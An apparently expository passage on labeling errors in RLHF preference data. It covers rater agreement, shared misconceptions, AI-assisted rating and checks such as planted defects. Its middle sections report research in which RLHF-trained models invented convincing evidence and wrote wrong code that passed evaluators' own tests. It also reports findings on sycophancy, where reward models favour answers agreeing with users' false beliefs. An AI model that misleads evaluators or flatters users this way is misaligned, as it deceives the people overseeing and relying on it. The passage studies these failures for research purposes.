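*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) calculates how widely wrong answers must scatter for agreement to show that an answer is right. The study used AI models that read charts. A program redrew the same data in eight styles, and a model answered the same question about each version. If the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/*L* of all wrong answers, then, given enough answers, any answer that makes up more than 1/*L* of the total must be right. When *L* is 3, a little over a third is enough. With two options, only one wrong answer is possible, so *L* is 1 and even a unanimous answer may be wrong. Scatter was limited in the chart data too. On questions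 where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%.

### What a majority vote does to the batch

The table shows how many of the 1,000 comparisons would have a wrong label if the developer kept the majority's choice.

| Raters per comparison | Wrong on the 900 | Wrong on the 100 | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 90 | 22.5% |
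| 3 | 55 | 97 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 24 | 99 | 12.3% |
| 9 | 5 | nearly 100 | 10.5% |

Taking the majority vote of three raters cuts the error rate on ordinary comparisons from 15% to 6%, but raises it on misleading ones from 90% to 97%. Most of the batch is ordinary, so the labels improve overall, and a developer who can afford three raters should probably hire them. But adding more raters can't bring the overall error rate below 10%.

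Adding raters also changes the kind of error that remains. Misleading comparisons account for 40% of the wrong labels with one rater and about 95% with nine. Random errors partly cancel out in later use, whereas errors with a common cause tend to skew results in the same direction. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) make the related point that errors in labelled text can bias research results even if the labels look highly accurate.

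Meanwhile, the agreement rate rises. Two separate panels of three raters would reach the same majority verdict on 89% of the comparisons and 95% of the misleading ones.

### Answer keys and experts that inherit the error

Some projects build their answer key from items on which all the raters agreed. With three raters, about 629 of the 1,000 comparisons get a unanimous label, and 76 of those labels (12%) are wrong. All but three of the wrong labels come from misleading comparisons. Requiring more raters to agree makes the key less accurate, because raters are unanimous more often on the misleading comparisons than on the ordinary ones. The key is wrong on 13% of its items with five raters and on 16% with ten.

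A rater might be as good as her colleagues on ordinary comparisons but right on 90% of the misleading ones. She would then match the three-rater key on 76% of its items, while a typical colleague would match it on 85%. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 16, she would pass 45% of the time and her colleague 84%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a consensus key when they hired people to label themes in recorded community conversations. For one set of conversations, 15 people labelled the same 19 quotes, and the researchers picked four test questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed. They used the questions only to check that annotators had a basic understanding of the task. That is sensible, but such a key cannot distinguish someone who misunderstood a quote from someone who understood it better than the other 15.

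Suppose instead that the staff write correct answers for a random sample of the batch. The raters score 77.5% on average, or 85% after a manager drops the items that nearly everyone misses.

How well expert re-rating measures the raters' error rate depends on whether the expert judges the misleading comparisons correctly. An expert who makes no mistakes disagrees with 22.5% of the labels, which is the raters' error rate. If the expert makes no mistakes on ordinary comparisons but, like the raters, is right on only 10% of the misleading ones, she disagrees with 15% of the ordinary labels and 18% of the misleading ones, or 15.3% overall.

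A second expert of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The two experts would disagree on only 1.8% of the batch, so a manager would conclude that each has an error rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 9%. If the manager then corrected for a 1% expert error rate, the estimate of the raters' error rate would be about 14.7%, still nearly eight points too low.

### Selecting raters by agreement

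Suppose two of a project's ten raters know more than the others, or take more time, and are right on 90% of the misleading comparisons. All ten are equally accurate on the ordinary ones.

| | The two better raters | The other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Average agreement with colleagues | 70% | 74% |

The two better raters agree with the other eight on only 18% of the misleading comparisons, which lowers their average agreement rate. If the manager keeps only the eight raters with the highest agreement, the team loses the only two people who usually get those comparisons right. The average agreement rate rises from 73.0% to 75.3%, while average accuracy falls from 79.1% to 77.5%. Software that keeps everyone but gives more weight to raters who agree with the rest causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

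Someone who clicks at random agrees with her colleagues 50% of the time, so an agreement cutoff of 60% would remove her and keep the two good raters, while a cutoff of 72% would remove all three.

Agreement also depends on who is on the team. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, although the task and guidelines were the same, and the paper attributes most of the variation to the annotators rather than the texts. This is a reason not to pick a team for its alpha alone, though it doesn't show that the low-agreement teams were more accurate.

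OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This method removes good raters only where the researchers make the same error as the other raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' methods, Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They screened for the most prolific workers instead. Screening by output avoids removing raters who are right to disagree with the others, but it may reward people for clicking quickly.

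### Where shared errors come from

The false explanation of lift fools raters because many of them learned it at school. Other shared errors come from the project itself.

All the raters on a project work from the same instructions, and clear instructions raise agreement whether or not they are good. For example, if the instructions tell raters to reward detail and say nothing about checking facts, careful raters will apply that rule consistently and agree with one another.

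Time limits can have the same effect. Raters with only a minute per comparison cannot look things up, so they all judge a response by how it reads.

In that minute, raters mostly notice surface features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes length and fluency among the common sources of error in preference data, because longer answers look more helpful and raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Researchers have measured several such biases. A bias of this kind affects many comparisons at once, including those on subjects where raters know little and have no mistaken beliefs.

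Raters who get feedback on known-answer items learn any errors in the answer key. If the key favors longer responses, a rater who used to pick the shorter response when it was better will learn to pick the longer one, and both her score and her agreement with colleagues will rise.

Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar problem when they trained an AI model on its own most common answers to the redrawn charts. Its accuracy fell in all five runs. Earlier work on ordinary photographs had reported gains from such training, so it does not always do harm. The result suggests, by analogy, that rewarding raters for agreement is risky, but raters, unlike the model, can object to a wrong answer key.

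Working conditions might also push raters in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress changes which responses people prefer, and that raters with the same workload and monitoring may change in the same way. They present this as a hypothesis to test and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking. They also distinguish a stress-induced shift in everyone's preferences, which biases the average label even when raters are otherwise independent, from correlated errors, which reduce the information each extra label adds.

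### When raters use the same AI assistant

Raters who ask the same AI assistant which response is better can agree even when their own judgments would have differed. In September 2026, 404 Media published two reports on contractors who help train OpenAI's models. In one, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) described hundreds of people who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses.

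Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had dismissed contractors for handing such work to AI. According to an internal document, some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

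Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, too many em dashes and very fast completion. Under their instructions, they may not use detection software, which is considered unreliable, or tell a suspected contractor what raised the suspicion. Most of these signs appear only in written work, such as a critique, so speed is about the only clue when a rater copies an AI model's choice between two responses.

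The reports rely on leaked documents and a few anonymous contractors. They do not show how many preference labels came from AI, or whether the contractors used the same assistant. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the second report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

In the 1,000-comparison batch, suppose each rater hands a random half of her comparisons to the same assistant. The assistant always gives the same answer to the same comparison. It is exactly as accurate as the raters, at 85% on ordinary comparisons and 10% on misleading ones. Accuracy stays at 77.5%, but agreement rises from 75.3% to 81.4% because both raters repeat the assistant's answer on a quarter of the comparisons. Majority voting also becomes less useful, since with three raters the error rate on ordinary comparisons falls only to 10.5%, compared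 with 6% if they work alone.

A more accurate assistant would improve the labels, so a developer might want raters to use it. But the developer would no longer get independent human judgments, and agreement between raters would partly measure how often they used the assistant.

Schroeder and colleagues tested what happens when a project supplies the suggestions itself. In their experiment, 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. Some saw only the quotes, while others also saw labels suggested by a language model. Those with suggestions were no faster but more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. The language models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels. The task involved themes with several plausible answers, so the effect may be weaker on comparisons with a clear right answer. But raters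 who face a misleading comparison may have no strong reason to reject a suggestion that matches their first impression.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' attributes from text, showed annotators a model's output only after they had recorded their own judgments, to keep those judgments independent.

### What high agreement does establish

Defenders of agreement rates can reply that most projects have plenty of random error, and that agreement rates limit how large it can be. If a share *m* of raters depart from the majority choice on a comparison, two raters disagree on it with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is between *m* and 2*m*. The average of *m* across comparisons is therefore between half the disagreement rate and the full rate.

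In the example, raters disagree on 24.8% of comparisons, so departures make up between 12.4% and 24.8% of the labels. The true figure is 14.5%. If the raters had agreed 98% of the time, at most 2% of the labels could be departures, and the manager could rule out widespread carelessness. This check is useful because 135 of the 225 wrong labels in the example are ordinary mistakes that more care or more raters would reduce.

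Agreement rates also help detect some kinds of bad faith. One contractor told Cox they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response. In the example, a rater who always picks the response she considers worse would agree with each colleague only 24.8% of the time, and the manager would notice at once. If every rater did the same, the agreement rate would return to 75.3%.

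The limit on total error, random and shared together, is far looser. One of the two raters is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 12.4%. But it could be as high as 87.6% if both are wrong on every comparison where they agree.

High agreement does imply high accuracy under three assumptions:

- every comparison has a right answer;
- raters' errors on any given comparison are independent, so nobody copies a colleague or a shared assistant;
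- on every comparison, each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Accuracy is then at least as high as the agreement rate, so raters who agree 90% of the time are right at least 90% of the time. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. The raters in the example are right 77.5% of the time on average, but they would also have to be right more than half the time on the misleading comparisons.

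Stronger assumptions allow an estimate instead of a lower limit. If three raters make independent errors across the whole batch and all do better than chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine each rater's accuracy. For the first rater,

$$2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

where $A_{12}$ is the agreement rate between raters 1 and 2, and so on. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that their own methods for larger groups also give consistent estimates under standard independence assumptions. In the example, all three agreement rates are 75.25%, and the formula gives 85.5% for everyone.

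Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tried the three-judge solution on programs that decided whether a phrase named, for example, a river or a vegetable. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. The builders had worked hard to make the programs' errors independent, yet joint errors were roughly nine times as common as independence would predict, compared with only twice as common in the 1,000-comparison example. A second method looks for the solution with the least dependence between errors, and it was off by only half a point. But with three raters from the example it would again give 85.5%, because the least dependent solution is the one in which no rater falls for the misleading comparisons.

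*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) accepts the general agreement equations but rejects the solution for independent judges, because that solution can contain an irrational square root. Accuracy on a finite set must be a ratio of whole numbers. For a manager who wants a rough figure, the assumption of independence is a bigger problem.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper with the same main title, used logical constraints as an extra source of information. If programs label the same phrase as both a city and an animal, at least one label is wrong, however closely the programs agree. No such constraint applies to a preference label on a single comparison.

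A manager who cannot rule out misleading comparisons can still set a lower bound on accuracy. If raters work independently and at most a share *μ* of the comparisons is misleading, accuracy is at least *A* − *μ*, where *A* is the agreement rate. With 90% agreement and at most 5% misleading comparisons, at least 85% of the labels are right. Estimating *μ* requires someone who can tell which response is better when most raters cannot.

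## Shared errors found in preference data and what training does with them

The batch of 1,000 comparisons is an invented example, but researchers have found real errors that many raters share. Finding them requires a second set of judgments from people with more time or knowledge.

### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, investigated what people consider when they give a response a single quality score. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Most of the responses came from four language models. One group of workers from Prolific scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group looked for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, and "inconsistency", which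 meant misreporting information given in the request.

Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and inconsistency had much less effect.

Raters may forgive factual errors or not notice them. Nobody had told the first group to look for errors. The second group checked for errors before giving overall scores, and its scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the first group's were. This suggests that noticing matters, although raters who have just marked an error may also feel obliged to lower the score.

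The usual quality checks looked fine. As an attention test, the researchers mixed in responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated these below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. Agreement, corrected for chance, was also good, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

Workers correctly marked the misplaced responses as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them than in the other responses. The same models had written both, so the misplaced responses should have been about as accurate as the rest. A bad first impression apparently biased the workers' judgment of the facts, so asking about accuracy separately does not guarantee that workers will judge it independently.

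### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the responses. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. Workers judged 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true rate of each kind of error.

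The table shows how often workers and researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals. The last column gives the minimum share of errors the workers could have missed, on the generous assumption that every error they marked was real.

| Style | Workers | Researchers | Missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
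| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

Workers ranked the first three styles in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the most errors in cautious responses and the fewest in assertive ones. Anyone relying on them to choose the more accurate of a cautious and an assertive response would therefore tend to get the wrong one. Majority voting had not removed the problem, since each figure for the workers already combines several people's verdicts this way.

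The researchers' figures come from at most about 60 responses per style, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The difference between the workers' and researchers' figures is firmer evidence. It was 17 points larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

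Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do it. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

More assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, so this does not prove that tone raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with a Cohere model that had not been trained this way. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differ in other ways.

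### Answers that agree with the user

Raters also tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in 2023 in preference data released by Anthropic, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, add that the preference remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

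Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favor agreeable responses. A rater may think the agreeable response is kinder, even if she does not share the user's belief. Or she may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the response that confirms it, as most raters do in the wing comparison. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

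One study tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement. It used factual questions and had the user either state a mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or object to the model's first answer. For each prompt, the study generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The rate was similar across reward models and question sets.

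This suggests that the bias was still present in recent reward models, although they scored the factual answer higher on most prompts. The evidence about raters is indirect, since a reward model may score a false answer higher only because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and some public preference datasets contain labels from AI models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also lists 2025 studies in which language models went along with illogical medical requests or endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. These studies show that models still flatter people, but a finished model's behaviour is not enough to establish what its raters preferred.

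### Longer answers

Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer responses up to the point where the text became repetitive. They also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this preference partly to the wordy, chatty style of ChatGPT's answers.

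Raters can be right to prefer a longer answer, because it may contain more of what the user needs. The preference becomes a shared error when raters reward padding, or when extra detail makes a false answer look well informed. Hosking and colleagues did not vary length while holding content fixed, so their result cannot separate these cases.

It also dates from 2023, so it cannot show how strong the preference is among today's raters. Surge AI's complaint that Arena voters reward length suggests the preference persists, but the company published little evidence for this.

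### What a reward model learns from each kind of error

Random and shared labeling errors affect a reward model differently. Suppose 90% of careful raters would pick the better of two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model matches that share when it scores the better response ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, above the other.

If the raters record the opposite of what they meant on a random 20% of comparisons, the better response gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, and the score gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. This matches Cai and Li's formula with an attentiveness of 0.6, which is one minus twice the share of flipped labels.

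Random flips pull the share of labels favouring the better response towards one half, but not past it as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The reward model still learns to prefer the better response, and extra labels help. With 20% flips, the majority of five labels is right 89% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right more than 99% of the time.

In a misleading comparison like the one about the wing, 90% of raters pick the worse response, so the reward model scores the better one 2.20 points lower. More labels only narrow the estimate around this wrong value. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.9 to −1.5 with 100 labels and from about −2.3 to −2.1 with 10,000.

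A reward model is rarely trained on thousands of labels for one comparison, but it can learn the same mistake from features that many comparisons share. If raters prefer confident false responses to hesitant true ones throughout a dataset, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, including on subjects that no rater considered.

Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't reveal errors that those raters share. A reward model that prefers the worse response in the misleading comparison matches 90% of new labels, which is more than the 74% matched by one that prefers the better response in the comparison with random flips.

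Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for agreement with the user. They assume unlimited data and compare responses that endorse a user's false belief with responses that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices, the reward model scores the agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of those choices favour agreement. If the formula fits poorly, the same result is guaranteed only if the raters' bias toward agreement is larger than the error in the fit.

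The average log-odds can favor corrections even when agreement wins more labels, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh a mild general bias toward agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings. In the tenth, the correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the labels overall, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections get the slightly higher average score.

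### From scores to answers

In the last stage of RLHF, the language model learns to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira and colleagues work with the exact solution to this problem. If the original model gives response *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the reward model scores it *r*(*y*), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

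$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If every false answer to a question has one score and every true answer another, training multiplies the odds of a false answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where Δ is the false answer's score minus the true one's.

The table applies this to a model that gives the false explanation of lift in 20% of its answers before training.

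| Raters' labels | Labels for the true answer | Its score lead | False answers at β = 1 | False answers at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and well informed | 90% | +2.20 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Well informed, 20% random flips | 74% | +1.05 | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Careful, with the shared error | 10% | −2.20 | 69% | 95% |
| Shared error, 20% random flips | 26% | −1.05 | 42% | 67% |

Harder training makes up for random flips, which slow the improvement, but it makes the model worse when raters share an error. The last two rows also show that removing careless raters can do harm. If the remaining raters all believe the false explanation, their less noisy labels raise the share of false answers from 42% to 69% at β = 1.

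The result also depends on how often the model gave the false explanation before training. A rate of 1% rises to about 8% at β = 1, and a rate of zero stays at zero. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with a simpler method: drawing several responses from a model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. They first used responses from a different model to sort prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement or correction higher. As they drew more responses per prompt, the chosen response endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often where correction did.

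They also propose to fix this by subtracting a penalty from the score when a response endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more agreeable than it was before, but have not yet tested it in training. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would have to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

### When training changes the comparisons

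Training also changes the comparisons that raters see next. The model makes fewer of the mistakes that raters notice, while those they overlook remain or become more common. Developers then collect labels on the new model's responses, so a later batch may contain more misleading comparisons than the first.

In the example from the last section, raters were right on 85% of ordinary comparisons and 10% of misleading ones. The table keeps those rates fixed and changes only the proportion of each type.

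| Misleading comparisons | Accuracy | Agreement | Wrong after a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15% |
| 20% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 24% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 76.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 78.3% | 52% |

If training raises the share of misleading comparisons from 10% to 30%, accuracy falls by 15 points while agreement rises by 1.5 points, even though the raters have not changed. With 1,000 comparisons labelled twice, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a manager would probably not notice the rise, and if she did, she might mistake it for a small improvement.

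These shares are assumptions, and agreement could also fall in a real project, because responses from a better-trained model tend to be closer in quality. The share of misleading comparisons may not keep rising either. If the model that gives the false explanation of lift in 20% of its answers writes two responses independently, exactly one of them is false 32% of the time. After training at β = 1, when 69% of its answers are false, that figure is 43%. At β = 2, it drops to 9%, because both responses are usually false. A fall in misleading comparisons can therefore mean that the model has almost stopped giving the true answer.

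### Test items from an older model

Known-answer items will not reveal this change if they contain responses from the earlier model. Good items take work to write, so project teams have a reason to keep using the ones they have.

Suppose raters score 77.5% on test items drawn at random from the first batch, with a correct answer key. Months later, the ordinary comparisons come from the new model and 30% of them are misleading. The test items are the same, so raters still score 77.5% on them, although they now judge only 62.5% of the ordinary comparisons correctly.

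Old items also become easier to recognize as the new model's style moves away from its predecessor's. Fresh items with a correct key would show the fall to 62.5%, but the manager might then blame the raters for carelessness when the comparisons had become harder to judge.

### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training affects people's ability to judge a model. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

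In the reading task, a small language model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a different small model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human judgment because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests.

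The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. Wen and colleagues had first tested a larger group on ten items each and dismissed people with very low accuracy, so these evaluators had passed a known-answer test. They had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

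The outputs came from 250 problems per task. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
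| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs more often, but correctness hardly improved. For the version trained with Arena votes, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that accepts the results as reported. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance.

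Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. Evaluators also tried about as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and false positives rose much less.

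Some evaluators explained their choices. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for both answers. In the programming task, its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, evaluators caught an error in the original model's program with their first test. The trained model's program passed every test they tried, although it failed more of the full test set than the original's did.

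Wen and colleagues do not report agreement between evaluators in the main experiment, but the false-positive rates give some idea of it. If two evaluators each accept 46.7% of wrong answers, judge independently, and find every wrong answer equally convincing, they will reach the same verdict 50% of the time. If each accepts 70.2%, they will agree 58% of the time. Both figures would be higher if some answers were more convincing than others. Agreement on these wrong answers therefore probably rose as the evaluators got worse.

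### What a second team found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, started with the original code to build on the result. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. While looking for the cause, they found problems that made misleading answers far more likely.

The most serious errors were in the reading task. The code cut the passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. The language model usually could not determine the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so training could reward little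 except how convincing an argument sounded.

An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. The paper does not discuss the effect of leaving it out and presents the training as a standard RLHF procedure.

In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect the token limit encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. They did not repeat this experiment and are less sure how much these faults matter.

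They re-ran one of the three settings, the reading task with Arena votes. The original code reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's scores rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle it, and had that model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was earning higher scores by giving fewer correct answers.

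The missing text does not fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, correctness stayed close to chance but did not fall as scores rose, whereas in the original experiment it had. The change of model or prompts had therefore removed part of the original effect, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

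They did not repeat the human study. They accept as clearly true the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed products through training on users' reactions. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update fits that description. But they object that the experiment shows little about how often paid raters' labels have this effect in ordinary RLHF.

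### The reply, and what the two papers support

Wen's team replied in an earlier version of the critique (2025) that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They still regarded the result as unintended because they had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. They also argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, but conceded that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended.

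The reply has a point about raters. Someone with a minute per comparison may well judge an argument without reading its source, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn to judge in much the same way. But hurried raters do not explain why the language model could not see the passage. A developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the text, and once Chandna and colleagues let it, the model learned to answer correctly much more often.

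Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than the first one made. When a model usually cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot distinguish right from wrong, training can make its wrong answers more convincing to careful people with limited time. The critique does not overturn this claim, because the evaluators did accept more of the wrong answers. But the increases of 18 to 24 points in false positives do not estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

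It is unclear whether the problem disappears when the model has the information it needs. The corrected model was wrong on 28% of questions, and no one has reported showing those wrong answers to human evaluators. If evaluators accepted a larger share of them than of the original model's mistakes, the remaining errors would be harder to find even though the model had improved. Repeating the human study on the corrected model would answer this.

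## Checks designed to expose shared errors

Wen and colleagues had the right answers from the start, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones. A manager rarely has right answers for a whole batch of preference data, but she can get them for a small number of comparisons, and choose or build those comparisons so that a shared error would show. There are at least six ways to do this, which differ in cost and in the errors they can reveal.

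### Planted defects

Raters can be asked to compare a good response with a copy that contains a known flaw, such as an email summary with the sender's name changed. To test for a shared misconception about how wings produce lift, a manager could take an accurate explanation and add the false claim that the two streams of air meet again at the trailing edge. If most raters pick the version with the false claim, they share the error.

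Ten well-chosen items are enough to detect an error this strong. A rater who is right 85% of the time would get three or fewer right in about one in 7,000 tests of this kind, while a rater who is right 10% of the time would do so in 99% of them.

Flaws that raters overlook are harder to detect than flaws that attract them. A rater who sees no difference between the two versions picks the sound one half the time, and gets three or fewer of ten items right only 17% of the time. The manager can pool answers across raters. If 20 raters judge ten items each, they give 200 answers, which is plenty to tell 50% accuracy from 85%. The manager can also ask raters to explain what is wrong, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

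In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked for explanations when they tested code reviewers at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one. Other contractors, from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the programs. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program.

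The reviewers still caught far fewer of the bugs than ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version trained to criticise code. The contractors who planted the bugs were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, so the choice of bugs did not favour the models.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. Gaps in knowledge are a likely cause of shared errors, because reviewers who don't know how a library behaves will all pass the same bug and so agree with one another.

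Planted bugs are not a representative sample of a model's own mistakes. The ones in this study were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs in OpenAI's records, but those records included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught. Natural bugs that every rater misses appear in neither set. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later collection of flawed solutions for research on overseeing AI, has the same problem. Domain experts validated its errors, and models made some of them without being prompted to fail, but *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that inserting flaws is always somewhat artificial.

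The main difficulty is knowing which flaw to plant. A manager who believes the false explanation of lift will never plant it as a flaw. She can get ideas from past audits and user complaints, and McAleese and colleagues suggest training AI models to insert flaws that resemble natural ones. Training on a narrow set of flaws can also do harm. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and raters who get feedback on such items might do the same.

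### Pairs that differ in one respect

A manager may suspect that raters respond to a cue such as length or confidence, even if she doesn't know which facts they get wrong. To test for confidence, she can write a plain and a confident version of both a true response and a false one. Each rater sees only one of the four possible pairings of a true version with a false version for a given prompt. The table shows how often raters pick the true response in an invented example.

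| | False response is plain | False response is confident |
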